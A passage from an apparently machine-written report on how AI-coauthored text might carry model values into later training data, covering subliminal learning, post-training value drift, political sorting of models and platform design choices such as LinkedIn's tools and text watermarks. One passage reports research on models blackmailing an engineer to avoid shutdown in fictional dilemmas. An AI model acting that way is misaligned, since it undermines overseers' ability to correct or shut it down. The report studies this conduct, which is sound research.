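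Tang and colleagues also tested artificial sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Number frequencies alone can therefore transmit a preference, at least in some models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its parameters, but Tang and colleagues also produced the effect when they trained every parameter. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can acquire both the teacher's trait and related ones.

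Political preferences can spread in the same way as a harmless preference for cats. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.1 opposing preferences between demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then trained smaller student models on these teacher models' answers to questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. The students' opinions moved toward their teachers' in every combination tested, including those with Qwen and OLMo students.

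In all these experiments, a model supplied every answer or number the student learned from. Public coauthored text mixes the output of many models with human edits and a lot of human writing, and nobody has tested how much of the effect remains in such a mixture. Subliminal learning is therefore a stronger concern when a company trains a new model on the output of its own earlier one, especially if both start from the same parameters.

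### What post-training changes and what it leaves

Post-training can quickly change a model's stances. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during post-training, and recorded whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect. When a small Llama 3 model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. When it was trained on another dataset, Alpaca, that probability hardly changed, and the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

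The neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers. If so, other organizations' models acquired the stance of one company's model through records of people using it. That would be the closest documented case to the inheritance the three premises describe, but the text consisted of chatbot answers rather than coauthored prose, and it was used in post-training.

Bhatia and colleagues found that later preference training usually changed stances much less. The preferred and rejected answers in common datasets take similar positions, so they provide little signal for changing a model's stance. One method, however, raised support on climate change by 0.27. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers clearly disagreed, preference training could reshape the model's values.

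Liu and colleagues examined how hard it is to remove a preference. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, and built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They measured a model's preference as

agreement with group 1 = n1 / (n1 + n2)

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of answers that match each group's majority. Post-training amplified the imbalance on questions the training had covered. If 70% of the training answers came from one group, for example, the model sided with that group more than 70% of the time. Having the model reason before answering reduced the amplification. On new questions, the preference moved in the same direction but by less.

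A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set removed an existing preference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on a balanced set left it nearly unchanged, and a strong preference disappeared only when most of the new examples came from the other group. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, no mixture of examples restored balance.

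Models kept traces of a preference even after it was reversed. Some models first leaned Republican and later Democratic. After further training on Republican answers, they switched on 83% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 28% for models that had leaned Democratic throughout. A model can therefore pass a test of its current stance and still return easily to its old one. But Liu and colleagues created the original preferences through fine-tuning, so their results are only indirect evidence about preferences from pretraining.

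In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama 3.1 model already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals and fine-tuned it on either general helpfulness or computer code. On 30 English test items about animals, its score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after helpfulness training. After coding training it was 65.2%, not reliably different from the starting score. The subject of post-training therefore affects what it erases. Every model in this comparison had trained on the compassion texts, though, so the results don't show whether those texts still had any influence on the 35.7% score.

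Tice and colleagues found that most of the benefit survived post-training, but a test at OpenAI also makes that result look less general. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, compared three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of the same documents about well-behaved AI, another on as many about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, but no safety training.

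On the original questions, the three versions still differed in the expected order, though by less. On more realistic conversations, the documents had inconsistent effects. The version with documents about badly behaved AI even did better than the other two on one broad test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents on longer tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI notes that inserting the documents earlier, using different ones or using more of them might work better. So far, pretraining effects seem to last best in situations that closely resemble the training text. In the experiments with planted web text, larger models also retained less of the influence after supervised fine-tuning.

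Anthropic's report *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) shows that post-training has a similar limit. It describes attempts to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

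Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic dilemmas brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. The main risk for inherited values is that developers correct a slant in the situations they test and leave it elsewhere. A slant on abortion would probably attract attention, but one on how to praise a colleague or describe a festival might not.

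### Fewer viewpoints or diverging models

People disagree about many moral and political questions, and a model that learns from text in which those disagreements have faded would represent fewer of them. This is an objection to inheritance even if each inherited stance is reasonable. The amplification that Liu and colleagues measured adds to the concern because it turns a modest majority in the training data into a larger one in the model. Asking the model for another viewpoint may not fully solve the problem. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes a loss of "in-context steerability across diverse perspectives", meaning that instructions become less effective at changing a model's viewpoint.

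Models could instead grow apart politically. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe a loop in which people choose models that suit their politics and those models then learn from their feedback. An earlier experiment supports the first step. Grok was more popular among Republicans and Claude among Democrats, and 71% of participants went back to a model they had already favored.

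To test the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained paired copies of three models on simulated feedback. In each pair, 90% of the simulated users were Democrats for one copy and Republicans for the other. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies of Qwen gave different answers 41% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. Random variation in training may account for some of these differences, but the average difference followed the politics of the feedback in all five runs of each model. The 90% split was deliberately extreme, and gentler training of Qwen and Mistral produced differences of only 3% to 4%.

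Törnberg and colleagues simulated the two steps together, and the models kept attracting more politically distinct users and moving further apart. No one has observed the full loop in commercial models. Pooling feedback could largely prevent it. In a test with two copies of a smaller Qwen model, the copies differed on 31.9% of answers when they learned from separate feedback and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population.

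If a company trains its writing tool on the suggestions its own users accept, that feedback could have the same effect as ratings of chatbot answers. Each tool would then make its users' texts more alike, while the political slants of different tools would diverge. Opposite slants would partly cancel out in a public web crawl, so the risk would be greatest for later models trained mainly on their own users' text and feedback.

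### Entrenched norms or a better public record

Another objection is that a model's training text reflects the norms of the years when people wrote it. If the model then helps write much of the next corpus, those older norms get extra weight. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues on such "lock-in", in which models' outputs reinforce their existing tendencies.

The recursion for human share suggests that the result would be a delay rather than a permanent freeze, as long as people keep writing. Suppose that models add no slant of their own and that human views on an issue move by g points per model generation. If h is the human share of new text, a new model eventually stays behind current human views by

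lag = g / h

A model trained only on human text lags one generation behind people's current views because its data are old. If humans wrote 50% of the training text, the lag is two generations, and if they wrote 25%, it is four. These figures assume that models don't affect how human views change. If assistants also slow that change, comparing models with people would understate the entrenchment.

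The theoretical analysis *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) concludes that repeated training on model output need not make models worse if every round includes real data. However, a model could keep its quality and still express outdated norms. The analysis also assumes that text is either human or synthetic, but coauthored text is a mix of both.

Much of the web is hostile or false, and removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. If developers train assistants to be honest and considerate, the text people write with them could give later models a better starting point than what people write unaided. Some evidence suggests that assistance softens tone, since readers of the UK political paragraphs found the writers less angry when AI had helped.

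However, a more pleasant record may not be better training data. Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked much better than removing text about AI, and many of those documents showed an AI considering a bad option and rejecting it. When an assistant removes the conflict from a text, it removes such examples too. Similarly, higher scores make the AI-written peer reviews kinder to authors but don't make them better judgments of the papers.

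The strongest evidence that training data can improve later models' values comes from documents researchers wrote for that purpose. The researchers chose which behavior to show, labeled the documents and could remove them if the results were bad. Nobody chooses which behavior text coauthored with AI will show across the whole corpus, and developers cannot reliably identify that text afterwards. The researchers' results are therefore a good reason to add chosen examples to training data, but only weak evidence that whatever text writing tools produce would bring the same benefit.

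## Design choices that change how much people write themselves

Companies that offer writing tools decide when help appears, how much text it supplies and whether any record of it remains. These choices could raise the share of public text that people write themselves or make coauthored text easier to identify. Researchers have tested only a few of these choices, mostly on short tasks with paid participants.

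### Asking before a tool writes

A platform can leave an AI writing tool off until users turn it on, ask them to choose, or wait for a request each time. Leaving it off would probably reduce use the most. Asking users to choose may barely reduce it, since most employers in Wiles and Horton's study accepted a draft when they had to answer yes or no.

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) studied an editor that suggested text only when writers asked for it. The 176 participants each wrote an email without suggestions, a project proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", presented as a writing coach. Each suggestion was at most one sentence long, and writers could accept or ignore it.

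Accepted suggestions still supplied about 31% of the text in the proposals and 28% in the cover letters. They also supplied about 31% in the 2023 experiment on social media, where suggestions appeared whenever writers paused. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed, but it provides no evidence that a request button alone keeps the model's share low.

Writers also felt less ownership of the assisted texts. On a seven-point scale, their ratings were 1.03 points lower for the proposals and 0.85 points lower for the cover letters than for the emails. Writing took about 0.9 points less effort. Each kind of help was used for a different kind of document, so the type of document may explain part of these differences.

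For half of the participants, the tool imitated a sample of their earlier writing. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points and the AI share of their text by five percentage points. A tool can therefore make people feel more like authors while they write less of the text. A company that only asked users whether the text felt like theirs would not notice that they were writing less of it.

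The main drawback of offering AI help only on request is that some people will forget the tool or never find it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that automatic suggestions may still make sense for routine text and for accessibility, if users can easily turn them off.

### Offering help after a first draft

If a platform offers AI help only after the user has written a draft, the user has already chosen the topics and the position. This seems to matter, because in the UK study of political paragraphs, AI rewriting changed readers' impressions of the writers less than AI drafting did.

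Time to plan is not enough to get people to write their own drafts. In the short-story experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, all participants had up to five minutes to outline a story before any of them could use AI. Of those who then got an assistant, 91% asked it for at least one complete draft. To get a human draft, a platform would probably have to keep the AI button inactive until the user has written some text beyond an outline.

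Requiring users to type some text before the AI button unlocks would take help away from people who find it hardest to start. Some users would also type filler to unlock the button. No experiment seems to have tested such a rule on a real platform.

### Correcting errors instead of rewriting

A tool that fixes only spelling, punctuation and grammar should leave the writer's ideas and most of the wording alone. But a model asked for corrections may make other changes too. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku to correct a student's grammar, it reversed the student's conclusion about self-driving cars.

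Showing each change separately gives the writer a chance to catch such errors. Software could also reject any correction that alters more than a few words in a sentence, although adding or removing a single "not" can reverse its meaning. The drawback is that people whose grammar is fine but whose text is hard to follow would get little help.

### LinkedIn's reversal

LinkedIn replaced its rewriting tool with a proofreader in 2026, as part of a wider effort against generic AI posts. Its earlier rewards for participation had encouraged AI use. Fortune (2024) described a badge that members could earn by contributing to "collaborative articles". A marketer who sold an AI tool for writing these contributions said that it had 8,000 users and that he had earned a badge only after using it himself.

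In May 2026, LinkedIn announced that it would limit generic posts and comments, including recycled "thought leadership" and text with obvious AI phrasing. Laura Lorenzetti, a vice president of product, said people needed to learn from real voices and lived expertise, according to TechRadar. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* reported that LinkedIn trained its classifiers on thousands of posts that editors had labeled as generic or original, usually with several people reviewing each post.

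LinkedIn made the larger change on July 30, when it added a "Seems like AI slop" button for reporting posts and said it would remove "enhance your post", the tool that rewrote members' drafts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that the company was blocking hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day. LinkedIn also planned to test a private notice telling members when their own posts might seem inauthentic.

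Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, said people come to the platform for real people and their real perspectives. But he wrote that "AI and slop are not the same thing", because many people use AI to refine their thoughts (Gupta, 2026, *LinkedIn is finally doing something about all that AI-written content*). The company also had a commercial reason. According to CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026), LinkedIn risks losing users to other platforms if they see too many low-quality AI posts, which Dan Roth, its editor-in-chief, said all start to sound the same.

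LinkedIn released the replacement, Post Proofreader, to paying Premium members in September. It shows suggestions as tracked changes, which members can accept or reject. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*, considers it somewhat similar to the old tool and describes the change partly as rebranding. How much the change raises the share of text that members write themselves therefore depends on how much the proofreader rewrites, and LinkedIn does not seem to have published a figure for this.

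In November, LinkedIn began ranking suspected AI comments lower rather than deleting them, and it stopped notifying people about comments it considered low-quality. In testing, views of "slop comments" fell by more than 20%, according to *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026).

More than a million people clicked the reporting button in its first two weeks, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026), though CNN gives this as the number of clicks. Even a million people would be less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's more than 1.3 billion registered users. The company also reported in August that views of posts it classified as AI slop were 40% lower than a few weeks earlier.

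These figures measure what people saw, not what they wrote. A post that reaches fewer readers stays on the site and can still enter a training set. The figures also rely on LinkedIn's own classifiers to identify slop, so they leave out any AI posts that the classifiers miss.

The detection company GPTZero estimates that the AI share of LinkedIn posts rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, based on more than 10 million posts seen by users of its browser extension. Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) presents this rise as happening despite LinkedIn's efforts. But LinkedIn removed the rewriting tool only in August, so these figures can't be used to judge whether removing it worked. They do suggest that the limits announced in May had not reversed the trend by July.

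### Rewarding distinct work

LinkedIn's ranking changes give members a reason to write less generically, because posts its classifiers flag are less likely to spread beyond the author's direct connections. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* tested a reward for originality in two experiments. In one, 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words, and in the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera.

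The researchers randomly gave half of each group an assistant based on GPT-5-mini, which participants had to use at least once. They also varied how people could earn a bonus. Some competed for a limited number of bonuses for the most original texts, while others could earn one by meeting a standard of technical quality.

The reward for originality made AI users' camera pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The results for stories were mostly in the same direction but could be due to chance. In both experiments, texts written with AI were still more alike on most of these measures than texts by people working alone.

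The extra variety seems to have come mainly from people's own writing and editing. In the median pitch, the assistant supplied 67% of the three-word phrases when people were rewarded for originality and 87% when they were rewarded for quality. People rewarded for writing original stories spent up to 50% more time on their instructions to the model, without a matching gain in variety.

Rewarding originality lowered technical quality somewhat. Of the two bonuses, only the one for originality was a competition with few winners, and the competition itself may have made people work harder to stand out. A platform that rewards originality also has to measure it, which gives people a reason to write whatever scores well. If a classifier penalizes familiar AI phrases, for example, people might mostly learn to delete those phrases.

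### Using more than one assistant

If similar suggestions make texts alike, using different assistants might keep them varied. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write an argumentative essay and a creative one. Some worked alone, some had one assistant (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and some had both. The assistants commented on the writer's text, using at most 50 words per comment. When a writer had both, each assistant had its own role, such as raising counterarguments or checking evidence.

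Of the 419 people recruited, only 247 passed the attention check and wrote two usable essays. The researchers had a model extract the key points of each essay and measured the average similarity between the points.

| Help | Similarity of key points | Gain in quality over no AI (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two assistants | 0.737 | 0.23 |

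One assistant made the ideas slightly but reliably more alike. With two, they were about as varied as without AI. However, the difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The two assistants also used different models and had different specialized roles, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the assistants, scored the essays' quality, although its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings of 83 essays.

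People with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often than people with one, and found the help less useful. A platform could avoid this by giving each user one assistant chosen at random from several, as Nguyen and colleagues did with models and personas. Different users would then see different suggestions. The platform would have to maintain several models and accept that some users get a weaker one.

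### Showing writers what they borrowed

A tool can make borrowing visible by marking or counting the AI-suggested words a writer accepts. Zhang and colleagues built an editor that showed suggestions in gray but turned them black once the writer accepted them, so in the finished text they looked the same as the writer's own words. They propose a running display of the AI share of a draft but have not tested it.

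In *Nonslop*, Edwards and Togelius (2026) made a game of avoiding words an AI predicted. Players answered short questions while a small language model predicted their next word. Using a predicted word broke the rules, which triggered visual effects and was recorded in a tally. Players could keep the word in easy mode, but the game blocked it in hard mode.

The 74 players didn't try to use any suggested words in 73.8% of their 214 responses. They tried least often in creative tasks (0.12 attempts per response) and most often in explanations (0.79). Edwards and Togelius argue that people will readily do without suggestions when the software doesn't present them as the normal choice, so much of the use of commercial tools may come from their design.

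The game is weak evidence for this. Players were told not to use the predicted words, and there was no comparison group that could use them freely. Many answers were also very short. The game counted an attempt whenever a player typed a predicted word, even if the player had thought of it independently. Explanations may simply contain more predictable words than stories do. More than half of the people who tried to load the game could not run it, mostly because of browser or network restrictions.

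Showing borrowed words would also miss borrowed ideas, because a word count credits everything the writer types to the writer.

### Keeping authorship records

An authorship record stores whether the user typed each passage in a document, pasted it or accepted it from a model, and the software updates the record as the user edits. The record can identify coauthored text more directly than a detector, which relies on the finished wording.

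Editing makes the record harder to interpret. If someone accepts a sentence and changes half of its words, the software needs a rule for deciding who wrote it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* compares the final text with everything the assistant wrote and calculates

AI share = runs of n words that came from the assistant / all runs of n words

A run doesn't count as the assistant's if it also appears in the instruction that produced it, because then the user wrote it first.

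The result depends on n, the number of words in each run. A 100-word passage contains 91 runs of ten words, and changing one word in the middle alters ten of them. It contains 98 runs of three words, and the same change alters only three. Long runs therefore understate borrowing in edited text, while short runs can match by coincidence. The researchers used ten-word runs for the stories and three-word runs for the much shorter pitches.

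Training teams could use these records to remove machine-written passages, give them less weight or label them. But a crawler usually copies only the visible text of a page, so the platform would have to publish the records with the page or include them when it licenses its data. The records would show that text from a chatbot was pasted, but not who wrote it. They can also be wrong, as VS Code's false credits to Copilot show. Recording how people write also raises privacy concerns, especially if an employer or school can see the history.

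### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes green tokens slightly more probable. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can repeat the division for each token and count the green ones.

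In ordinary human text, about half of the tokens will be green. For a text with T tokens, of which G are green, the detector calculates

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

About one in 30,000 human texts would score above 4 by chance. The table gives expected scores for a watermark that makes 75% of a model's tokens green, an illustrative value.

| Text | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model text | 7.1 | 22.4 |
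| Person replaces 30% of tokens, scattered at random | 3.5 | 11.0 |
| Person replaces 50% of tokens, scattered at random | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Person writes 70% and accepts 30% in long passages | 2.1 | 6.7 |

Scattered edits weaken a watermark a lot because changing one token also changes the green list for the next. If a person replaces 30% of the tokens, only 49% (0.7 × 0.7) of the original pairs of adjacent tokens remain. A watermark can stay clear in a long article after heavy editing, but usually not in a short post. Paraphrasing the text with another model can remove the watermark almost completely.

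The watermark is also weaker when the model has little choice of words. An AI proofreader that only corrects the punctuation in a user's sentences would leave almost no watermark. This helps in estimating the share of human writing, since such text is still essentially human.

Watermarks suit training pipelines better than authorship records in one respect, because the pattern is in the words and survives copying. Checking for a watermark also takes much less compute than running a large detector. But it requires access to the keys, and each company has its own. Publishing a key would help people remove or forge the watermark. People who run open-weight models can leave the watermark out.

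A company can check text for its own watermark, which would help it avoid training a new model on its earlier models' output. Google, for example, has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot with a system called SynthID since 2024. To exclude output from one another's models too, companies would have to share their watermarking keys or offer a checking service.

### The EU's marking rule

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide text-generating systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The Act set a starting date of August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers reached a political agreement in May 2026 that gave systems already on the market until December 2. The duty is therefore very new for most existing writing tools.

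The article exempts systems to the extent that they "perform an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A spelling checker clearly qualifies, and a tool that writes a whole post from a topic does not. Rewriting tools are harder to classify. The exemption depends on what the tool does to the text, so one that reversed a writer's conclusion would have trouble qualifying even if it were labelled a "grammar" tool.

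A separate rule requires people and organizations that publish AI text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it. The rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exempts much coauthored writing, so readers will often see no label. The machine-readable mark could still help training teams, but only if it survives editing and the teams can read it.

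### The case for leaving tools on

Writing tools save some people a lot of time, as the Copilot trial found for email and Wiles and Horton found for job posts. The savings are smaller when people care about the result and have to evaluate the suggestions. In the short-story experiment, people with AI took 18.6 minutes on average, compared with 20.6 for people without it.

AI tools can help people writing in a second language produce clear messages that readers won't dismiss for their mistakes. Someone who finds typing painful or slow benefits from every word the software completes, and a person with dyslexia may need help with whole sentences. These writers may publish ideas they would otherwise keep to themselves. A lower share of human-written text could therefore come with a wider range of people taking part in public discussion.

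This argument is plausible, but the experiments described here give little evidence of how large the effect is. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward American styles, a possible drawback for people writing outside the culture a model favors. Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the loss of ownership between people with more and less experience of assistive technologies, but such experience is not a measure of disability.

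Supporters of opt-in settings reply that a tool turned off by default is still available, since anyone who needs it can switch it on once and keep it on. But some writers who would benefit from the tool may never find the setting. Similarly, far fewer people agreed to donate their organs when the default was not to donate than when they were asked to choose.

A platform could avoid much of this problem by asking every user during setup whether they want AI help with writing, with nothing preselected, and remembering the answer. It could ask separately about corrections, completions and full drafts, so that someone who needs help with spelling does not have to accept offers to write the whole message. Accessibility settings could turn on more help in all of a user's programs.

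Penalties for AI text could harm people writing in a second language more than opt-in settings would. Roth told CNN that LinkedIn is not entirely opposed to AI because "not everyone is a born communicator". But a classifier trained to recognize generic prose may also flag careful second-language writers who rely on standard phrases or have a model polish their text. LinkedIn has not published error rates for these writers.

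### Would people switch to chatbots?

Removing a built-in tool raises the share of human-written text only if enough of the tool's users go back to writing for themselves. Roth said that LinkedIn members already run posts through Claude or Gemini before publishing them, and the built-in tool was less popular than LinkedIn had expected. Many of the tool's users could probably switch to a chatbot easily.

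Switching could even increase the amount of machine-written text. If m_tool and m_chatbot are the fractions of words that each writes in a typical text, and s is the share of the tool's users who switch, then removing the tool lowers the machine share only if

s × m_chatbot < m_tool

Removing an AI rewriting tool can lower the share of words people write themselves if users switch to chatbots that write more of each post. Suppose people use the tool for 20% of a site's posts and it supplies 30% of the words in them, or 6% of all words on the site. If the company removes it and 60% of those users start pasting in chatbot drafts that are 90% machine-written, chatbots then supply 10.8% of all words (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9). With these invented numbers, removal raises the human share only if fewer than a third of the tool's users switch. If the tool had written 90% of the words in those posts, removal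 would raise the human share as long as some users went back to writing alone.

This suggests that platforms have more to gain from removing automatic full drafts than from removing light editing. Keeping a good built-in proofreader might also give people less reason to switch to a chatbot, where a request for a small correction can easily turn into a request for a new draft. The platform would lose its authorship record if they switched.

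Change.org provides the best evidence that some people don't switch to outside chatbots when a site has no drafting tool. Its petitions changed far more in the countries with its drafting tool than in Australia, where users had only outside chatbots. Many people therefore accepted a draft on the site but would not have gone elsewhere for one. But that was in late 2023, when fewer people used chatbots regularly. A platform could measure the effect today by removing its tool for a random group of users and comparing their share of AI text and number of posts with everyone else's.
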